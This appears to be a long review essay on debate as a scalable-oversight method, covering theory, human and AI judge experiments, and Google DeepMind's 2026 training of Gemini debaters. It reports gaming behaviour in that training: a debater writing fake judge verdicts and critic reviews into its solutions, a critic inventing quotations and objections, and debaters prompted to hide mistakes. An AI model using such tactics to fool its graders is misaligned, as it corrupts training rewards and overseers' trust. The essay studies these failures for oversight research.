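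In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. The guaranteed part alone is about three times the Alignment Project's entire fund for 60 projects, which came to about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution.

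Resolution will spend some of the money on small and medium-sized experiments but plans no large training runs. It could therefore test debate on smaller models, but someone else would have to train frontier models to debate.

The institute still had an alignment team after the departures. In August 2026, the Alignment Project's website offered grant holders that team's help in shaping their projects and an expert to discuss ideas with. The institute also tests whether models sabotage safety research, as in Souly and colleagues' study. It is less clear how much new debate theory the institute itself will produce now that Irving and Pfau work elsewhere.

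### Proofs as a filter for automated research

Resolution has a second argument for theory because it wants AI models to do much of its research. Models can produce results quickly, but some of the apparent progress will be false. Proofs and experiments can both screen out false progress, so a project that uses both should waste less effort and let each person supervise more models. Resolution's founders think that even a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds of experiments. They cite the recent refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, as evidence that models are ready for this work.

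They also write that their "theories and proofs will be toy", so a further experiment could always add to the confidence a proof gives. This is hard to reconcile with valuing one proof above a thousand experiments, unless the proof is meant to help choose research directions rather than to show that a system is safe.

Theorems about toy models can serve that more modest purpose. Li and colleagues' lower bound gives researchers a reason to stop looking for a much more efficient protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. A negative theorem can still mislead, because a protocol that fails against the worst possible debater might work against the debaters that training produces. A positive theorem about a toy model shows only that an idea is worth testing.

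Checking a proof also doesn't show whether its definitions are the right ones, and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. The prover-estimator paper had the wrong definition of stability for about a year. Proof-checking software might have caught that mistake when the proof failed, but it could not have shown whether the arguments people care about are stable.

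Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to fail on choices like these. They also worry about shared errors, which are possible here too, since a thousand correct proofs could all depend on one convenient assumption about how debaters learn. Resolution plans to have models from different families check each other's work, which helps only if those models have different blind spots. Resolution cites Bowkis and colleagues' paper and agrees with much of it, writing that it isn't confident automation will work in time even if the AIs aren't scheming.

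Resolution also argues that theory offers more sources of ground truth than raising a benchmark score does. This is true of the mathematics, since a computer can check each step of a formal proof. But a proof can't show whether real arguments are stable or whether a real model's training finds the equilibrium. Automated theory will probably speed up the search for protocols, but people will still have to make the harder judgement of whether each protocol's assumptions hold, and they may have many more protocols to judge.

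### Too few bets

The founders could have joined an AI company, which would have given them better access to models. They stayed independent partly because they believe most safety research at the companies has "collapsed into too few total bets, most of which are purely empirical". They think it is hard to pursue anything else there, because people get drawn into urgent work on current systems. They also want to be free to speak out ("we might need to yell") if they find only obstacles.

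They give no count of projects to support this criticism, and debate is a partial counterexample. Brown-Cohen did much of the theory described above while at Google DeepMind, which also trained Gemini models to debate. But the claim is about most research at most companies, so one company with one or two theorists does not refute it.

OpenAI had endorsed a similar division of labour four months earlier in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced its contribution to the Alignment Project. The company says that laboratories are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing. It wants independent researchers to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, in case today's dominant methods stop working. On this view, a company can reasonably pursue few approaches itself if it pays others to pursue more.

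Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed Resolution's launch in *Import AI 461*. Clark thinks the industry can more or less manage today's failures by monitoring models and fixing what goes wrong, but will need better methods before AI systems start building their own successors. Clark also values having an organisation outside the companies that can raise the alarm, and repeats Resolution's description of the companies' approach as "essentially reactive" without disputing it.

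Dividing the work this way is a problem only if the companies ignore what outsiders find. Resolution says that no theory-focused non-profit has yet changed how companies train frontier models. This matters for debate because a better protocol has little effect until a company trains with it.

Resolution could also narrow the field outside the companies. It recruits from the same small pool of experienced researchers as other groups, and admits that this may make the shortage worse. To keep its research varied, it plans to give several directors substantial control over their areas. But Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far, and also partly funded the work of Li and colleagues and of Lechner and colleagues. A change in Coefficient Giving's priorities could therefore affect much of the independent theory on debate. Resolution hopes to raise money from other sources later, and will pass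 on a small part of its grant to outside researchers.

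## Testing whether debate helps a judge: experiments from 2022 to 2026

Debate can train an honest model only if the judge's verdicts are a good reward. Starting in 2022, several groups tested this by having people or language models argue about questions with known answers and counting how often the judge chose correctly. Nearly all of these experiments were inference-only.

### From no gain to a gain on short stories

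The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three quotes. 194 workers on Mechanical Turk had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Depending on the round, they had the story alone, the story and the quotes, or the story, the quotes and the arguments. They chose the right answer most often when they had the story and the quotes but no arguments.

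The opposing arguments were written independently, so neither pointed out the other's flaws. The same group therefore added written replies and gave more carefully chosen judges five minutes per decision. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) report in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* that this didn't help either. Judges who read the arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and quotes, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant.

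In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same stories but changed almost everything else. The judge never saw the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. The debaters could quote the story, and the software marked real quotes so the judge could trust them. Most of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. The baseline was consultancy, in which one person argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

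Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous, so the researchers put the highest achievable score at about 92.5%. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The evidence for the ten-point gap is modest (p = 0.04). The conditions also weren't perfectly matched, because the team added consultancy months after the first debates.

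With GPT-4 as the debater, the gap between debate and consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 was a bad liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by comparison, fooled the judge 40% of the time. An experiment with weak debaters can therefore make consultancy look much safer than it would be with a skilled liar.

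Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better arguments out of language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges who couldn't see the story were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants got more persuasive. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) saw a problem with the consultancy result because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

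In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained both the judge and the debaters. They trained the judge to give calibrated probabilities. They trained the debaters, which were versions of Meta's Llama, by preference optimisation, a method that takes two speeches and makes the model more likely to produce the one that did better with the judge. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but its accuracy did not improve significantly in any of the consultancy baselines.

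The baselines are at least as informative as the main result. In double consultancy, the judge hears one consultant for each answer, but neither consultant responds to the other:

| Protocol | Judge's accuracy, easy questions | Judge's accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate beats single consultancy by nine points on both easy and hard questions. On the easy questions, almost all of that lead comes from the judge hearing both sides. On the hard ones, hearing both sides accounts for a little over five points, and the debate itself adds nearly four more.

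### Why hiding the text makes gains easier to find

All the positive results so far depend on the debaters having information the judge lacks. Michael explained this setup as a practical choice, since repeatable tasks for sandwiching experiments are hard to find. Hiding a story from the judge makes anyone who has read it an expert.

Debate can easily help a judge who hasn't read the story. The judge starts close to 50% accuracy, and any genuine quote is new information, so the honest debater can often settle a dispute by finding the right passage. Some of the gain may therefore come from having two debaters search the text for the judge, which is useful but different from helping the judge evaluate an argument.

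Two years before its Gemini training study, Google DeepMind tested whether debate helps a judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions with images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and its only disadvantage was usually that it was a weaker model.

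Debate beat consultancy on every task. On the tasks with a hidden article, it also beat a judge who answered without the article, but not one who could read it. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over having the judge answer alone. Khan and colleagues had found the same in a smaller side experiment. Kenton and colleagues conceded that consultancy was probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

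They got a more encouraging result when they let the AI choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When the AI faced an opponent, the judge did slightly worse if the AI had chosen the right answer, but was much better at noticing if the AI had chosen the wrong one. This tradeoff is good for training, because rewarding wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

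### When a critic helps a weak judge

By 2026, the open question was why debate helps on some tasks but not others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this without hiding any information from the judge. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of rebuttals, a weaker model from the same family decides whether the solution is correct.

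They scored the judges with macro-F1, which measures separately how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions and averages the two. This stops a judge from scoring well by always agreeing with the proposer. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who always agrees has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026, they added competition mathematics and reported these scores:

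| Task | Debater and judge | Full debate | Answer and one critique | Consultancy | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
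| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Almost all of the benefit of debate comes from the critic's first message. Where debate helped in the original experiments, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. For labelling answers, one independent critique is therefore about as good as a debate and costs less. Elasky and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to training, where the later speeches might still be useful.

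They count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy. I would count only the four in which the judge did better with debate than with the answer alone. With gpt-oss on maths, the judge's score fell from 0.750 on the answer alone to 0.682 after the proposer defended it, and adding the critic for a full debate only brought it back to 0.746.

On the original five pairings, debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It wasn't enough for the model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since that was true of every pairing. The judge also had to check what the critic said, as the stronger judges did in most of the transcripts the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the reviewed consultancies, but in only 16% to 31% of the reviewed debates,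 where it tended to summarise the critic's view.

Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. On the three successful pairings, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted a wrong solution by 7 to 10 points, without making them reject many more right ones. But the size of the gain depends on the prompt, and a simpler one reduced debate's lead over consultancy on code from 14 points to about 7.

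Even the stronger judges may defer to the critic more than this suggests. In the June post, the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from judges accepting the claims of a usually correct critic without checking them. That works as long as the critic is trying to be right, and the critic here was given no incentive to do otherwise.

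A commenter whom Elasky and colleagues address as Julian, evidently Julian Michael, objected that the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that scalable oversight needs tests in which someone is trying to mislead the judge. They agreed that their debate isn't adversarial and said they want to train models on both this version and a zero-sum one. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed gains of 2.5 to 10.9 points over consultancy on the five successful pairings.

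### People who corrected their beliefs, and models that mostly didn't

A judge may also start with a firm but false belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct such beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

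People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) but barely changed after a consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started below 50%, so its score would have risen even if the debate had left people guessing at random. With about 90 people in the group, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The result looks stronger alongside that of a separate group who read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. That improvement wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but the final score is harder to attribute to guessing.

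The AI judges started much higher, because they already knew many of the facts. Of five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite significant. All three small open models got worse, and Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed judges to hold particular beliefs, half of which were false, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 7 and 10 points, and the other commercial models barely changed. The paper's title is a little too strong, but debate clearly did not reliably help AI judges.

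Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. This would explain the human judges' gains and the earlier results with hidden stories. It would also mean that an AI judge that can already answer the question is a poor substitute for a person who can't.

### What the experiments revealed about judges and baselines

Theorems about debate usually describe the judge as a procedure that answers questions, perhaps with some errors. The experiments found problems that this description leaves out. For example, human judges stopped debates too early. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the other debater had no chance to respond. Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

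Kenton and colleagues suspect a different problem with AI judges, that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models trained and selected mostly to answer questions directly. Training models specifically to judge might help, but giving them more tools doesn't always. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports a small experiment on fictional material that varied how much information the judge had and how many facts it could check.

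Using a panel of judges helped people more than it helped AI models. Carro and colleagues combined people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy further. When the AI judges on a panel were copies of the same model, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often (25.8%) than incorrect ones (17.7%). In panels of different models, they gave up incorrect answers more often. Replacing one AI judge with several copies may therefore increase agreement without improving accuracy.

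A theorem can show that honesty wins under certain assumptions without showing that debate is better than asking the judge directly or adding a single critique. Someone choosing a training method needs that comparison, so experiments need baselines. The consultant can be too weak a baseline. In a comment on the forum post about the 2024 DeepMind paper, one reader proposed training the consultant to be convincing with a slight preference for bad answers, to see whether its honesty was more than luck.

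It is also unclear how far these results extend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that the judge's success in debates on one set of questions rose with its general capability. This is encouraging only if judges' capability keeps pace with that of the debaters. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that experiments designed around debate don't generalise to other oversight protocols, and propose a common benchmark.

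### Could any of these experiments have found an obfuscated argument?

Irving thought there had been too little detailed empirical work on obfuscated arguments because experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect them. He wanted more experiments with human participants and datasets designed to probe for such arguments. His objection also applies to the later studies by Elasky and Carro and their colleagues.

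Part of the problem is sample size. With 128 questions per task, a judge's measured accuracy is uncertain by seven or eight percentage points either way, so a trick that worked in one debate out of twenty could easily go unnoticed. But more questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because an obfuscated argument depends on a flaw that the honest debater can't feasibly find.

The story questions don't allow for that, because an honest debater can reread the whole story in half an hour and quote the passage that contradicts the liar. In programming, the critic can give an input on which the program fails, without finding the mistake in the proposer's reasoning. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern doesn't directly apply to their protocol because the theory assumes a different structure. A better explanation seems to be that the critic can give such counterexamples. The rules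 of the water-pipe debate that Barnes and Christiano described didn't let the honest side win that way.

The rules of the debate also matter. OpenAI's team found obfuscated arguments after switching to structured rounds. Later experiments mostly returned to free-form exchanges, in which the judge weighs everything at once. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. Free-form debate gives a dishonest debater little reason to build a long chain of claims, and a limit of 100 words per turn leaves no room for one.

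The number of rounds also made little difference. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate after one round and two, Kenton and colleagues saw little effect from changing the number of turns, and Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals. In the 2018 theory, extra rounds allow a weak judge to settle harder questions. If they have no effect, either the questions could be settled without them or the debaters couldn't use them, and the experiment hasn't tested recursive debate.

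The best chance of finding obfuscated arguments was in Kenton and colleagues' very difficult science questions, where nothing was hidden and a short quote couldn't settle the answer. But their main measure was the judge's accuracy, which is the same whether an obfuscated argument fooled the judge or the judge simply misunderstood. To tell these apart, researchers have to establish that the honest debater knew the answer was wrong but couldn't show why. Elasky and colleagues' transcripts would be an easy place to start, since they include cases in which the critic was right and the judge still got it wrong.

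Irving is therefore right that we couldn't have learned much about obfuscated arguments from any of these experiments, and the absence of the problem from their results isn't evidence that it is rare. Testing for it would require a dataset with flaws that the debaters can't find but whose location the researchers know. Factoring problems would meet this requirement, but it is much harder to meet with ordinary questions about physics or research.

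The experimenters had mostly set out to answer a different question, and they acknowledged the gap. Michael and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a strong dishonest strategy might exist that their debaters had failed to find or had given up on too early. They explained that rereading the transcripts wouldn't settle this, because one would have to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. They proposed putting more pressure on the debaters to win, which might only be practical with AI systems that can debate well. A debater trained against a judge can discover tricks that a dataset would miss because its designers hadn't thought of them.

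## Google DeepMind's 2026 training of Gemini debaters

In 2026, Google DeepMind trained debaters from its Gemini family against an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues, who published the results in August, wanted to know whether a critic could fix a known fault of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, a model answers questions and an AI judge's verdicts supply its reward. The model's answers improve at first, but then it usually finds errors that the judge makes repeatedly, and its reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, and judge hacking is one form of it.

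In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say they expect AI judges to become more important because no program can check whether code is easy to maintain or whether open-ended research is good. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is too much for a person to rate quickly. The researchers expect companies to use the current generation of models to judge the next one, so the judge will usually be weaker than the model it is training.

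### The game and its judge

The debaters argued about competition mathematics questions similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Each question came with a reference answer, so the researchers could see when the judge was wrong. They kept these answers out of debate training because debate is meant for tasks where nobody has a reference answer.

The debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out questions by itself. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues compared four ways of training it:

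| Training | What the judge reads | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only (RLAIF) | Alice's solution | Share of the judge's votes |
| Debate | Alice's solution and Bob's critique | Share of the judge's votes |
| Debate with rebuttal | Solution, critique and Alice's reply | Share of the judge's votes |
| Verified rewards (RLVR) | Nothing, as there is no judge | 1 if the answer matches the key, otherwise 0 |

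Training with verified rewards shows roughly how well the model could do if the reward were always right.

One network plays both Alice and Bob. Each can reason privately at any length, and the opponent and the judge see only the message that follows. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Bob's critique is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he loses reward in proportion to any excess.

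To train a turn, the software keeps the earlier turns fixed, has the model write several versions of that turn, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. Training then makes the model more likely to write the versions that receive higher rewards. In a two-turn debate, about half of each batch trains Alice and the rest trains Bob.

The researchers needed a measure of the judge that would reveal gullibility, which plain accuracy can hide. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

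MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers the judge accepts and rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 85% and the MCC is 0.58. Now suppose Alice learns to impress the judge, who then accepts 74 of the right answers and 22 of the wrong ones. Alice's win rate rises from 80% to 96%. The judge's accuracy drops only to 77%, but the MCC drops to 0.24. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

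### Two points higher, and no collapse

When Alice trained with only a judge, her reward kept climbing while the MCC fell steadily, and the accuracy of her answers rose and then declined. With Bob in the game, the MCC held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy rose more slowly and then levelled off.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
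| Verified rewards | 77.30% |

The gap between judge-only training and verified rewards is 4.67 points. Debate closed 2.11 of them, or 45%.

That percentage is uncertain because Kenton and colleagues trained with verified rewards only once. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of their 95% interval for that run, debate would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than judge-only training, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, and the judge-only figure pools three.

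Kenton and colleagues care more about debate's accuracy levelling off than about the two-point difference. The 72.63% figure overstates how well judge-only training would do in practice, because choosing when to stop requires the answer key. Without the key, a developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising after the answers have started to get worse. Stopping debate training late loses little accuracy. On the tasks debate is meant for, the realistic comparison is therefore with whatever accuracy judge-only training has fallen to by the time someone stops it.

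A stable reward doesn't prove that the debaters have finished learning, because Alice and Bob could both be improving at the same rate. The researchers therefore matched each version of a debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither showed consistent progress. The researchers also saw no clear signs of the cycle that Irving and colleagues described in 2018, in which honest debaters forget how to refute lies and one of them starts lying again.

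Other attempts to stop the hacking failed. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, Alice hacked it even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. In preliminary runs, allowing draws or using a critic that didn't learn did no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

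### What the debaters learned to exploit

Without an opponent, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob, and to write the judge's verdict in them. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. She also claimed authority, relied on shortcuts and said problems were flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

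One of the published transcripts shows this with a problem about a secretary's typing. A boss adds nine numbered letters, one at a time, to the top of the secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is done. The problem asks how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. Alice assumed that letter 9 would come first after lunch. Any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile, so she answered 2^7, or 128.

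But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the letter might arrive partway through the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all 128 cases gives 704. After her solution, Alice wrote an imaginary review in which Bob found no flaws and the judge followed every step, and she predicted an "easy win". The judge accepted her answer, though a critic could have exposed the mistake with one sentence about letter 9.

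When Bob took part, Alice stopped impersonating people, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob developed two main strategies. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. He also complained about ambiguities, such as whether a number had to be real, which won him some votes but rarely a majority. In one debate, Alice minimised an expression by using a value that its variables could never reach. Bob explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against her. In another, Bob invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge rejected the objection after checking the algebra.

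In some runs Bob was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and in others to make the strongest case against Alice. He often conceded early in training, but late in training he rarely did under either prompt.

Kenton and colleagues don't need Bob to be honest, because only Alice's first answer matters after training. They want Bob to behave like a highly motivated lawyer who argues the case regardless of the truth. They found him disappointing even by that standard. He pointed out real mistakes, but he also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must find Alice's solution catastrophically wrong.

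Tricks against the judge also seem to carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the questions, the model with verified rewards did much better on those questions than on new ones, but the difference was smaller with an AI judge. This is probably because a judge makes the same mistakes on every question, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. A few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a model to fool it on many others, a risk that theorems about debate had given no reason to expect.

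### The word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and the judge's bias towards long messages let him win on almost every question. Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, her reward doesn't depend on being right, so training can't teach her to answer correctly. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default result of debate training with current models and protocols, and that developers have to restrict the players to prevent it.

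Part of Bob's advantage comes from speaking second. He can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write something that will withstand any critique he might make. Kenton and colleagues consider some of this advantage useful because it forces Alice to make an overwhelmingly convincing case. But the game needs balancing, because Alice learns only if she wins more often when she is right.

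Training went similarly with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. But a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may also stop Bob from making a good criticism. OpenAI's players had the same difficulty in 2019, when they needed more than their 250 characters to expose a switch between two senses of "the iceberg". Kenton and colleagues hope to replace the limit with better rules or a judge that is harder to fool. In a concurrent open study, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), judge hacking got worse during debate training.

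### A weaker judge and one more turn

To find out when extra turns help, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could seldom solve a problem itself. The weakened judge performed best in debates with a rebuttal, less well in two-turn debates, and worst with no critic. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal made her almost as accurate as training with the normal judge in two-turn debates. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

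This is better evidence for extra rounds than the inference-only experiments produced, and it agrees with the 2018 theory. But the debates did not resemble the ones in the theory. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice replied in capital letters and accused him of misconduct. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal, perhaps because Alice could point out false quotations.

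In two-turn debates with the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a worse judge does slow learning. If so, inference-only tests miss the more important measurement, because they measure only how good the judge is at the start.

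### Debaters with instructions to mislead

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution and give a wrong final answer. At first she obeyed, though not always skilfully. In one solution she wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." As training went on, she stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as she had without it. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

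Alice also recovered without a critic, so debate doesn't fully explain the recovery. Later, judge-only training led to reward hacking, which debate resisted better. With the weakened judge and no critic, the bad instruction delayed the hacking, because Alice spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore that instruction.

In some runs with the weakened judge, Bob also had instructions to bring about the wrong verdict. Bob kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them, which made its verdicts worse. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did when Bob didn't have these instructions.

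Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test. A model with a misleading prompt still sometimes gives right answers, which training can reinforce, whereas a model engaged in exploration hacking would avoid them altogether. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that have learned bad goals.

### Knowing the truth and getting it across

Bob's reward levelled off early, so the researchers tested whether he could do better with the answer key. They replaced Alice with fixed solutions from another Gemini model and trained Bob in two ways. He learned reasonably well when he only had to say whether a solution was right, but made slow progress when he had to lead the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

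In ordinary debate, Bob always gains by attacking Alice, but in the second task he also had to defend her when she was right. Still, his slow progress suggests a limit on what debate can do with this judge. For soundness, the critic must both know that a claim is false and be able to convince the judge. Bob could recognise many wrong answers, but he had difficulty learning to turn that knowledge into arguments the judge would accept.

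### Where the results touch the theory

Theorems about debate assume a reliable judge, which theorists knew was a demanding condition. But no theorem implied that a preference for long critiques would be the bias that made debate fail. The judge's reliability also changed as the debaters trained. In every set-up without a critic, Kenton and colleagues saw the model learn to hack the judge. They suspect that a model trained strongly enough will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent.

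The safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires good play to imply honesty. When DeepMind trained the debaters without a word limit, Bob became extremely good at winning while Alice's answers got worse. A high win rate is therefore not evidence of honesty unless one also knows how the debater is winning.

Theorists had also worried about unequal debaters, and Irving proposed using the same model or similar ones. Kenton and colleagues used a single network, and Bob still had a large advantage. Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues avoid this problem by preventing the critic from using rhetoric. Since the Gemini critic wrote free text, its tricks don't refute the theorems about those protocols. One could see the word limit as a crude version of their restrictions. But neither protocol would have been easy to use here, because most mathematical solutions are unstable.

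Another difficulty is that the judge in the Gemini debates had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a flawed argument can still end in the right answer. If Bob finds a flaw, the judge may therefore have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. In slides for a 2024 talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the motivation from complexity theory as "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one." Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that having to solve the problem removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

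The transcript about the unreachable minimum shows this happening. The judge quickly agreed that Bob had found a real flaw, then tried several times to find the true minimum and failed. It ruled against Alice because one of her steps was wrong. The verdict was correct, but the judge would have rejected a right answer with a faulty derivation for the same reason. Judging the reasoning instead of the answer would be closer to the theory, but the answer key covers only final answers, so the researchers would have had no easy way to tell when the judge was wrong.

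### Why Google DeepMind puts experiments first

Google DeepMind's safety researchers explained their general approach a year before the Gemini study, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). They acknowledge that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they think very capable AI could plausibly exist by 2030 and doubt that these approaches will be ready in time. They therefore want "anytime" methods, which a company could put into practice quickly whenever necessary, and concentrate on those that fit into its existing training process. Debate with an AI judge fits fairly well, because it replaces the source of the reward and leaves much of that process unchanged.

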